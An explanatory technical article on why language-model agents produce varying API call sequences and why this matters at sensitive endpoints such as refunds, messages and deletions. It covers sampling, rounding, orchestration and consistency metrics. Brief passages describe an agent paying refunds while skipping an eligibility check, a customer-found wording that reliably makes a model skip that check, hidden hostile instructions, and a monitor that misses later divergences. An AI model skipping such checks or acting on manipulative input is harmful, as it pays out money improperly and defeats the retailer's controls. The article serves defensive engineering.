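# Non-deterministic API call sequences from language-model agents and the risk at sensitive endpoints

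## Scripted API clients, language-model agents and sensitive endpoints

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from other programs. A shop's website sends such requests to look up an order, and an accounting package sends them to fetch a bank statement. Until recently, developers almost always wrote into a program's code which requests it would send and in what order. A language-model agent instead determines the order as it runs. It is a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The same customer message can therefore lead to different requests on different days. Much of this variation is harmless, but it becomes a security problem where a request can expose private data, pay out money or erase a record, because whether such a request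 is proper often depends on the requests that came before it.

### Endpoints, authorization and access tokens

An API consists of endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts one kind of request, such as reading an order or issuing a refund. The program that sends the request is the client, and the program that answers is the server. Most web APIs follow a style called REST. *Guidelines for the Secure Deployment of RESTful Web APIs* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a REST request into four parts: an address, a method, headers that describe the request, and a body that holds any data the client sends. The method names the operation. GET retrieves something, POST creates it, PUT and PATCH update it, and DELETE removes it.

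A GET request should not change the server's records. The other methods have side effects, meaning changes that persist after the request is over. Chandramouli and Butcher class updates and deletions as idempotent, which means that repeating the request has the same effect as making it once. For example, deleting a record that is already gone changes nothing. Creation is not idempotent, so a client that submits the same payment twice pays twice.

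Before acting on a request, a server has to establish who the caller is (authentication) and decide whether that caller may perform the requested operation on the requested object (authorization). For example, logging in to a shop authenticates a customer, but whether she may read order 5518 depends on whose order it is.

Programs commonly show their authority with an access token, a credential that the client sends with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a standard that defines one common way of issuing tokens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She gives her approval to a server that the photo site trusts, without sharing her password with the printing service. The server then issues the printing service a token with a limited lifetime and a limited scope, which is the set of operations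 and objects the token permits. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. The photo site checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but it has no information about why the client sent the request.

An ordinary scope does not specify the order of the operations it permits. A token that covers both checking a refund and issuing one can be used to issue the refund before checking it. REST servers tend not to enforce an order either, because they are meant to be stateless. Each request carries everything the server needs, and the server handles it without relying on the client's earlier requests. A developer can have the refund endpoint look in the database for a record of the check. Without that test, the correct order is specified only in the client.

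### A refund agent with seven endpoints

A retailer's support desk might use seven endpoints, six for refunds and one for requests to close an account.

| Endpoint | What it does | Side effect | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer | Returns name, address and contact details | None | Yes: confidential data |
| Read order | Returns what a customer bought and where it went | None | Yes: confidential data |
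| Verify identity | Compares a person's answers with the account and returns pass or fail | None | No |
| Check refund eligibility | Applies the returns policy to an order and returns yes or no | None | No |
| Issue refund | Pays money to a customer | A payment; a repeat pays again | Yes: moves money |
| Send message | Emails text to an address | A message that nobody can recall | Yes: hard to undo |
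| Delete customer | Erases an account and its history | Permanent loss of the record | Yes: hard to undo |

A sensitive endpoint is one that returns confidential data, moves money, changes permissions, or makes changes that are hard to undo. Five of the seven qualify. Of these, sending a message is the one a designer is most likely to approve without scrutiny. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, lists email and other outside channels among the assets that need protection because they can carry confidential data out of the organization. It lists them alongside customer records and irreversible actions such as transfers and deletions. Deletion is idempotent, so a repeated request does no extra damage, but the first request may already have done all the possible damage.

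The two checks reveal almost nothing and change nothing. They matter because a refund is proper only after both have succeeded.

### The scripted client

The retailer could automate refunds without a language model by using a scripted client, a program in which developers specify the API calls and their order in advance. The script reads the customer record and verifies the person's identity. If verification fails, it sends a message explaining this and stops. Otherwise, it reads the order and checks whether it is eligible for a refund. It then either emails a polite refusal or issues the refund and sends a confirmation.

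This program can produce three sequences, of three, five and six calls. A reviewer can read all of them before release and confirm that no refund goes out without both checks and that the code contains no call to delete a customer. Instructions for retrying a failed request would add more sequences, which the reviewer could also inspect. A tester who has exercised the script's branches has seen every order of calls it can make, though the script may still contain mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount.

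### The agent loop

In an agent, a language model replaces the script's branches. The word *agent* has been used more loosely, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that it now mostly refers to systems whose model chooses the actions and their order, as opposed to workflows that a programmer has fixed in advance. The orchestration is the ordinary software around the model, which builds the model's input, executes its calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model and the orchestration work together. For the retailer, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

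1. The orchestration assembles an input. It contains the retailer's instructions, a description of each of the seven tools with the arguments it takes, and the customer's message, which reports that a kettle from order 5518 arrived broken.
2. The model generates output. This may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a tool call, a structured request consisting of a name and arguments. Suppose it is a call to read an order, with 5518 as the argument.
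3. The orchestration extracts the name and the argument, builds the corresponding API request, attaches the access token and sends it to the endpoint.
4. The server returns the order record, and the orchestration adds the record to the conversation.
5. The orchestration sends the lengthened conversation back to the model, which generates either another tool call or a final answer.

The cycle repeats until the model stops producing tool calls or reaches a limit set by the orchestration. One output can contain several calls.

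The model never runs anything itself. It receives the developer's description of a tool and the results that come back, but not the code behind the tool, so a careless description of an endpoint can mislead it about what a call will do. Because the model doesn't run the calls, every call to the retailer's own endpoints passes through the retailer's software between the second step and the third, and that software can block it. Developers can't block calls to some other tools this way. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees the call only after it has happened.

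Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the loop in a compact form. In round *r* the agent has a state S, made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material such as the refund policy, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world, including the order database. From this state the model generates an output Y. The orchestration parses Y into an action A, the outside system returns an observation O, and the agent updates its state:

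Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

A script can also react to results, but only at the branches its developers foresaw. In the loop, the model generates its next output from a state that includes everything in the observation. An unusual remark in an order record can therefore influence the next call even if nobody wrote a rule for it. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate the effect with a support agent much like the retailer's. Given the same customer message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. These are all reasonable first steps, but they lead to different endpoints.

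Designers can choose how much of this freedom to allow. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's AI security guidance, describes a range of autonomy, from selecting a predefined workflow to composing multi-step actions at run time, and links how severe a security failure could be to an agent's place in that range. If the retailer's model only picked one of the three scripted sequences, a reviewer could still read all of them, though the model might pick the wrong one. The reviewer's task changes when the model composes the sequence call by call.

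### Counting the possible sequences

A call sequence, also called a trace, is the ordered list of calls made in one run, together with their arguments. Leave the arguments out for a moment and suppose that a run consists of exactly six calls, as the longest scripted one does. Each of the six positions can hold any of the seven endpoints, and the same endpoint may appear more than once. The number of possible orderings is therefore

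7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 7⁶ = 117,649.

Including shorter sequences of one to five calls raises the total to 137,256. Counting calls with different arguments as distinct raises it much further. For example, a refund call that accepts any whole-cent amount from one cent to 100 dollars has 10,000 possible versions.

The retailer would not want many of these orderings. In 51,012 of the six-call sequences, the agent issues a refund without first checking eligibility. (Of all the sequences, 5⁶ = 15,625 contain neither call. In the remaining 102,024, one of the two comes first, and by symmetry it is the refund in exactly half.) These figures count possible sequences and don't measure how often each occurs. The model's instructions, the tool descriptions and its training all make sensible orders more likely, and an agent will never produce most of the 117,649. But a reviewer will have difficulty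 knowing which ones it will produce, since there is no list of branches to read.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, says that traditional software follows fixed code paths, while an agent's "program" is assembled at runtime from natural-language prompts. It argues that agent loops with memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation. Predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action would then be equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in general. The survey concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

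That conclusion is too strong. The halting problem also applies to conventional programming languages, yet reviewers still approve particular programs because they are short and have few branches. The problem does not arise for an agent that the orchestration always stops after six calls, because it has a finite number of possible call orders. The obstacles to reviewing an agent are more practical. There are too many sequences to inspect one by one, and the rule that selects among them is in the model's numerical weights, which a reviewer cannot read as code.

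Non-determinism is easily confused with unpredictability. An agent is non-deterministic if the same visible input can produce different call sequences on different runs, for reasons that range from random sampling inside the model to changes in live data. It is unpredictable if nobody can say in advance which calls an input will produce. An engineer might remove the non-determinism and still have an unpredictable agent. If every run of the refund agent were exactly repeatable, it would make the same calls when given yesterday's complaint again, but the retailer still would not know which calls it would make tomorrow for a complaint worded in a way it had never processed.

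### NIST's draft guidance

The contrast between scripted and chosen calls has begun to appear in official guidance. NIST published the draft by Chandramouli and Butcher as Special Publication 800-228A on 18 May 2026 and took public comments until 2 July. It supplements SP 800-228, a guideline on protecting APIs of every type. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) completed that guideline in June 2025, and NIST expanded it in March 2026. NIST had announced no final version of the supplement on its *News & Updates* page by 2 December 2026, so it remains an initial public draft and is not binding.

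Most of the draft concerns ordinary web APIs, and little more than a page covers threats from agents. Chandramouli and Butcher hold that an API faces the same threats whether an agent or a conventional web application calls it, but that the mechanics of the requests differ. The buttons and forms in a web application make its requests predictable. With an agent, the user writes in natural language and the agent decides which endpoints to call and what data to send. The draft lists threats that follow from this change, including hostile instructions hidden in text and chains of legitimate calls that developers never intended.

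Calling the threats the same is consistent with adding new ones to the list if the outcomes are the same and the additions are new routes to them. For example, an endpoint that doesn't check who owns an order will reveal a stranger's order to an attacker's script or to an agent that requests it by mistake, and the fix is the same in both cases. The draft's page on agents relies on articles by security companies, so its view is considered expert judgment and isn't based on measurements of how agents behave.

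The retailer's web form kept honest customers on the intended path, because they could not delete anything from a refund page with no delete button. It was never a real security barrier, since an attacker could always send requests straight to the API. When an agent replaces the form, an honest customer with a broken kettle can set off a sequence of API calls that no developer planned, and those calls will carry a valid token.

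## Why the same request can lead to different API calls

The refund agent turns its state (S) into an output (Y), the output into an action (A), and the resulting observation (O) into its next state. Two runs on the same complaint about a broken kettle can diverge at any of these steps. The customer's message determines the goal and the latest turn of the conversation, but the documents, tools and data in the state can differ between runs.

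Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter the agent's loop. Their typology gives six sources for the refund agent when model updates are counted separately from model serving.

| Source | Where it enters | Example | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Sᵣ → Yᵣ | A random draw lands on a different tool name | A fixed random seed, or no sampling |
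| Model serving | Sᵣ → Yᵣ | Other people's traffic changes how the model's scores round | Arithmetic that does not depend on traffic |
| Input construction | Sᵣ | A search returns a different passage of the returns policy | A saved copy of the whole input |
| Orchestration | Yᵣ → Aᵣ | A slow reply triggers a retry | The same software, settings and timing |
| Live data | Aᵣ → Oᵣ | The order's status has changed since yesterday | A saved copy of the data |
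| Model updates | Sᵣ → Yᵣ | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | The same model version |

### Token sampling

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

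Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature. Raising it spreads probability over more tokens, and lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring ones. The decoder, the code that picks the token, then usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the model scores the next position.

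Suppose the refund agent has verified the customer's identity and read order 5518. It should now check eligibility, but the wording of the complaint has left the model nearly undecided between that call and the refund itself. The two tool names begin with the tokens "check" and "issue". Let "check" score 12.0625 and "issue" 12.0000, with every other token too far behind to matter. Only the gap of 0.0625 counts, so at a temperature of 1

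p(check) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.0625)) ≈ 0.516.

The decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.516, the agent checks eligibility; otherwise it tries to issue the refund. In 1,000 runs, about 484 would attempt the refund first. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the check only to about 0.65, because the two scores are nearly equal. Lowering the temperature has more effect when the scores are further apart. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example of a support agent, looking up the order scores 2.5 and the runner-up scores 1.35. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the lookup from 0.64 to 0.87.

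The refund numbers are invented, and a model with clear instructions would normally score the check much higher. But the model draws every token this way, including those it writes while reasoning about what to do, so a run has many points where the leading options can have similar scores. Sampling alone can change an agent's behavior. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made different calls on repeated runs at temperature 1, even though every tool always returned the same output for the same input.

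Sampled runs are repeatable in principle. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the scores, seed and software are the same, the decoder picks the same tokens.

### Temperature zero and the order of addition

Developers who want the same calls every time often set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so serving software handles this setting separately and picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. In the example, that token is "check" every time, as long as the scores don't change.

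Rounding differences can change which API call an agent makes, even at temperature zero. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the representable values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If "check" scores 12.0625 and "issue" scores 12.0000, a rounding difference that moves "check" down one step and "issue" up one step reverses their order, and the agent issues the refund. At temperature 1, the same difference would lower the probability of the check from 51.6% to 48.4%, which would be hard to notice, but at temperature zero it switches the agent from always checking to always issuing the refund.

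The rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 three times, one at a time, leaves 1,000. But if two of the 4s are added together first, the sum is (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4), which becomes 1,000 + 8 after the first part is rounded, and that rounds to 1,010. Computers keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions, and the same thing happens in the last digits.

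The order of addition varies because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch to keep its chips busy, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a row of four numbers on a chip with two processors. When the row arrives alone, the software splits it between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right. For the four numbers above, the sum is 1,010 when the row arrives alone and 1,000 when it arrives with three others.

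A language model's answer to one request can depend on the other requests that the server processes in the same batch, which the customer cannot control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes this to a lack of batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on what shares its batch. For language models, the analysis rejects the widespread explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added as they arrive. The company's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits each time. They concluded that a server given exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers.

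Later experiments support that account. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results once the hardware, software, number format and division of work among chips were the same. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) describes a case closer to API calls, in which tool-using agents received identical prompts twice, without sampling. Only 100 of 180 pairs of outputs matched, and in some of the other pairs the agents took different routes to the same tools. Yet a rerun of one complete set of 80 tasks reproduced all 80 outputs exactly. That would be very unlikely if the differences were random, and it suggests that they depended on where in the run the server processed each prompt.

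### Making inference repeatable, and the cost

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the variety must have arisen later, because only eight texts left the majority at that point.

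The engineers then rewrote the relevant operations so that each adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

The rewritten operations were slower because a fixed order cannot be the fastest for every batch size. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version built into SGLang, a widely used serving program. LMSYS still recommended this version mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

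Tests on larger models during 2026 found greater slowdowns, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% of a server's throughput. They proposed a faster method that pads every batch to one fixed size with dummy entries, so that the fast operations always add in the same order. It suits large overnight jobs better than a support desk, because processing the padding wastes computation when few customers are waiting. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the repeatable modes of two common serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast operations that are already batch-invariant and stops the software from switching among them as traffic changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open model, also describes repeatable operations with minimal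 overhead. The slowdown therefore seems to depend on engineering and to be shrinking quickly, though a retailer that rents its model from a provider can't install any of these fixes itself.

Fixing the arithmetic for different batch sizes does not cover everything a server does to save time. An agent resends a growing conversation at every turn, so servers often store the work done on the earlier part and compute only the new tokens. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that reusing stored work can change the answer even when each request is served alone, because the computer processes a different number of tokens in one pass. *Vosti* (2026) treats determinism as a property of the entire serving system, including its scheduler and storage. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to one combination of hardware, software, number format and division of work among chips.

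Many developers cannot set the temperature to zero. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the temperature setting as unsupported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5, it warns that requests that include a temperature will succeed but the setting will have no effect.

### Which choices rounding can reverse

Rounding does not affect most token choices. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions 50 times each in batches with other, randomly chosen questions and recorded how far the token probabilities moved. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably. The pattern was much the same across the several small models and four kinds of chip they tested.

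Under the softmax formula, a small shift in token scores changes the probabilities most when the top tokens are nearly tied. With only two candidate tokens, shifting the gap between their scores by a small amount δ changes the leading token's probability *p* by about p(1 − p)δ at temperature 1. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. Fu and colleagues also point out that rounding can change which token ranks first, whereas changing the temperature never does.

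Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a model with half a billion parameters on the same texts alone and then in batches of 32. The model's top choice of token changed at 62 of the 32,640 positions they compared, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4% of positions where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. As a control, they ran each text alone a second time, and no top choice changed.

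A developer who tests an agent at only one text length could wrongly conclude that its model is perfectly repeatable. In their tests, one model showed no disturbance with 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but more than half of its score gaps shifted with 384-token texts in a batch of eight.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then tried to train the flips away. The usual training loss rewards a model for predicting the right token. They added a penalty whenever the gap between its two highest scores, z₁ and z₂, fell below a margin *m*:

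loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty. The margin is twice the disturbance that 99.9% of measured cases stayed under, because the leading score may fall while the runner-up rises. On a set of school mathematics problems, training with the penalty reduced flips by 35% compared with ordinary training, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

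The remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before, and the benefit disappeared on tasks unlike the training material. The researchers could train only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether larger models would respond the same way. Such training might make accidental reversals by the refund agent rarer, but it couldn't justify removing a check on the payment.

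### Changes in the agent's input

Rounding matters when the model receives exactly the same input twice, which is uncommon in a deployed agent. The orchestration rebuilds the input at every round, and Hydari and Iqbal note that if retrieval, memory or the tool list has changed, the new model call is not a repeat of the earlier one.

The retailer's agent might search a library of policy documents. If an employee adds a page on damaged goods overnight, a search that returned the general 30-day rule yesterday may return the new page today. The agent's memory can also change which calls it makes. A stored note that the customer once accepted store credit might lead the agent to offer credit instead of calling the refund endpoint.

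A change in the tool list has a more direct effect. Suppose the eligibility service is down and the orchestration removes its tool from the list until it recovers. The model then can't propose an eligibility check. It may tell the customer to wait, or it may propose the refund without one, because the refund tool is still on the list.

To test whether the model itself behaves consistently, an engineer has to save and resubmit the complete input, because resubmitting the customer's message will not recreate it.

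### Parsing, retries and agents working in parallel

The orchestration also parses the model's output text into an action, Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ), and parsing rules differ. If the model leaves a bracket out of a tool call, one parser repairs the call and sends it, while another rejects it and asks the model again. The second attempt is a new generation, and it may name a different tool.

Timing matters too. If reading the order takes longer than the orchestration allows, the software may send the request again, switch to a backup model or pass the customer to a human. A busy afternoon at the retailer's own database can therefore change the agent's path although nothing about the model or the customer has changed. (A retry is itself a danger when the call moves money.)

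Some systems run several agents at once, or let one agent send several calls together. One agent may fetch a customer's order while another looks up the policy. If the orchestration code adds each result to the conversation as it arrives, the faster server's result appears first in the next model call. Agents that share records can also change what the others find. For example, one may issue a refund moments before another reads the same order.

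Orchestration can also reduce variation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) reviews a study in which checking a plan against a fixed format before any tool call made most configurations fully reproducible. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes software that constrains how an agent carries out its plan. With this software, the order of tool calls was nearly fixed, and the remaining variation was mainly in the plan's wording. The gain comes from giving the model fewer decisions, and a system that gave it none would be a scripted client.

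### Live data and silent model updates

The same call can return different results because the result also depends on the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal write this as Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ), where Oᵣ is the result, Aᵣ is the action, ℰ is the system that carries it out, and Eᵣ is the state of the outside world at that moment. Reading order 5518 might return "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday. The model then generates its next call from a different record, so that call may differ too. The difference may be correct, because a useful agent has to respond to what the database contains.

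The agent causes some of these changes itself. After a successful refund, the order record shows that the customer has been paid, so submitting the same complaint again to check for consistency tests the agent on a different case. A fair repetition needs a copy of the database from before the first run, or recorded responses in place of live ones.

A provider may put a new or retrained model behind an existing name without notice. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, a critique of deterministic inference, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) list these silent updates among the sources of variation. They also note that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that identifies the serving configuration, but promises only mostly consistent results.

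Sampling and rounding make runs differ within the same day, whereas a model update can shift every run from one day to the next. If a test suite passed in March, before an update, that result applies to a model the retailer no longer uses.

### How small differences compound

A typical refund takes five or six calls, and each depends on the ones before. Suppose a longer case involves ten choices, and that at each of them the agent follows its usual path with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it follows the usual path throughout is

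0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an agent makes ten choices and has a 0.95 probability of staying on a given path at each one, about four runs in ten would depart from the path somewhere. With twenty choices, 36% of runs would stay on it throughout. Raising the probability to 0.99 would keep 90% of ten-choice runs on the path. The choices don't have to be independent, as long as the probability holds at each choice for runs that have stayed on the path so far. The calculation also assumes that every choice is equally uncertain, which is less realistic, because in practice a few close decisions probably account for most departures.

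The same arithmetic applies to tokens, where a flip rate below 1% can change more than half of a model's answers. In the mathematics test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the model with ordinary training had 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 0.66%, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips occurred independently at that rate, 54% of answers would contain at least one. In the test, 53.8% of answers differed.

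A changed token often makes no practical difference. The wording of an apology doesn't affect the refund endpoint, and an agent that reads the customer's order before verifying their identity may reach the same decision as one that verifies identity first. The serious cases are those where different wording leads the agent to take a different action.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such case in a coding agent running at temperature zero. The agent had to add a method to a Python web framework. In two runs, its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. Working from different results, the first inserted its code in the wrong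 place and failed, and the second succeeded. An engineer comparing the two transcripts would find no error at the point where they diverged.

### Repeatable runs can still be unpredictable

Removing every source of variation in the table would make the refund agent deterministic, but it would still be unpredictable. Xin and colleagues define batch invariance by writing an output as *y* = F(*x*, *s*; M, D, T; B), where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed, B the state of the batch, and the remaining letters stand for the model and the way it is deployed. Batch invariance guarantees that *y* stays the same for every B, but not when *x* changes, even by a comma. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changing a prompt's spacing, punctuation or capital letters, without altering its meaning, substantially changed how well models performed. "My kettle arrived broken" and "the kettle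 was broken when it came" mean the same thing but are different prompts. A changed row in the order database also produces a different prompt in the next round.

A non-deterministic system can still be predictable. For example, a script might choose at random whether to verify identity or read the order first, then proceed the same way each time. Its runs differ, but a reviewer can list both possible sequences and confirm that each is safe. For a sensitive endpoint, that list matters more than repeatability, because the danger is a sequence that nobody considered.

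Repeatable inference helps with debugging. If the agent skips the eligibility check once in 500 runs and engineers cannot reproduce the failure, they will struggle to find the cause. Repeating the failure exactly lets them change one thing at a time, such as a tool description or a policy passage, until they find what caused it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for this purpose, before release and after an incident, but warn against treating them as evidence of how the agent will behave in production.

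Repeatability can also help an attacker. Joshi and colleagues observe that an exploit, once found, works reliably against a deterministic model. A customer who finds a wording that makes the model skip the check before a refund could use it every time. Randomness would make the exploit less reliable, but it is a poor defense because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

### The case for keeping variability

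Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output should not be the default goal. In their view, a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and reducing it to one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty and its rare failures. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the mix of outputs stays the same, so that if the refund agent skips a check in 2% of runs today, it does so in 2% of runs tomorrow, regardless of traffic. Semantic stability means that the wording may vary but the meaning stays the same, so that every run refuses an ineligible refund. They would prioritize the last two over the first.

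Evidence suggests that variation can improve results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model solved 31.4% of a set of software problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, though another model did equally well at 0.2 and 0. Retrying helped more broadly. With a different set of tools, the first model solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

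That gain doesn't carry over to issuing refunds. In the same experiment, the model solved only 15.5% of the problems on all five attempts. A programmer can test five patches and keep the one that works, but a retailer can't discard refunds it has already paid. For actions that take effect immediately, the relevant measure is how often every run is acceptable, and variation lowers it.

Batch-invariant serving is also compatible with the argument for variability. Joshi and colleagues object mostly to taking the top token every time and to judging a model by a single run, and repeatable arithmetic requires neither. LMSYS's version accepts a separate seed for each request, so the decoder can sample at any temperature and still reproduce a given run exactly. The retailer could let its agent vary freely while working out what the customer wants, and record the seed so the run can be reproduced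 if something goes wrong. A rule in ordinary code can then determine whether the refund endpoint accepts the call, with the same result for the same call however the agent arrived at it.

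## How much agents' call sequences vary between runs

Researchers measure how much an agent's calls vary by giving it the same task several times and comparing the order of the calls, their arguments, or only whether the task succeeded. An agent can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a high score on any of them does not rule out an occasional improper refund.

### Sequence similarity and argument consistency

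Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two runs and ignores the arguments. It uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer run)

Suppose the refund agent handles a simple complaint in three calls: verify identity, check eligibility, issue refund. On another run it skips the eligibility check. Deleting one call turns the first sequence into the second, so the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67, even though the second run paid out money without the check. The same omission lowers the similarity less in a longer run, and leaving the eligibility check out of the scripted client's six-call sequence gives 0.83.

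For more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs. If nine runs out of ten make all three calls and one skips the check, 36 of the 45 pairs match exactly and the other nine score 0.67, so the average is 0.93. An agent that skips the check every time scores 1 because its runs all match.

Argument consistency is the number of name-value pairs shared by two calls at the same position in their runs, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. For example, two calls to the refund endpoint might agree on the customer (1042), the order (5518) and the amount ($40), but one gives the reason as "arrived broken" and the other as "damaged in transit". They share three of five distinct pairs, so their consistency is 0.6.

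### Outcome consistency and pass^k

A retailer may not mind which route its agent takes if every run reaches the same decision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

before averaging over tasks. One of their illustrations is an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. Here *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, close to the minimum of zero. Four approvals out of five would give 0.36. Five or none would give 1, so an agent that wrongly refuses every valid refund is perfectly consistent.

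*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* identical trials, so consistent failure earns no credit. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success.) If the refund agent has a 90% chance of success on every case, independently each time, its pass^5 is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Another agent might always succeed on nine of ten equally common kinds of case and always fail on the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but its pass^5 is 0.90. The retailer would much prefer the second agent, because testers can find the kind of case it fails on and send those cases to a human.

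The coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%. If every problem had been equally hard for it and its attempts had been independent, its pass^5 (the chance of solving a problem in all five attempts) would have been 0.344⁵, or about 0.5%. If it had always solved or always failed each problem, its pass^5 would have been 34.4%. The actual figure was 15.5%, so it must have solved some problems reliably and others only occasionally.

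### Ten runs each of 19 office tasks

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, by the independent researcher Abel Yagubyan, measured sequence similarity and argument consistency in six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 19 tasks were office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and emailing her, or finding a free hour in a calendar. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and gave fixed responses, so live tools would probably add more variation.

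Average sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69. Five of the models had similarities between 0.87 and 0.92 and produced about two distinct tool sequences per ten runs. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, varied more, with a similarity of 0.71 and 3.3 distinct sequences per ten runs.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 overstates how much the arguments varied. Argument consistency treats "Alice" and "alice" as different values even when a lookup would accept either. Yagubyan also scores a position as zero if the two runs called different tools there. A skipped call therefore lowers the argument score too, because it moves every later call up one position.

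Vague requests produced more variation. Four of the tasks were deliberately underspecified, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify the task before they try a different model, but this advice is based on only four underspecified tasks. A retailer can follow it only in part, because it can write clearer instructions for its agent but can't control how customers word their complaints.

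When two runs diverged, the first difference came at the first or second call 60% of the time. The paper recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only those two calls with a reference trace. But even the tasks rated hard took only three calls on average, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. In the retailer's six-call sequence, the eligibility check is the fourth call and the refund is the fifth, so this monitor would miss a divergence at either.

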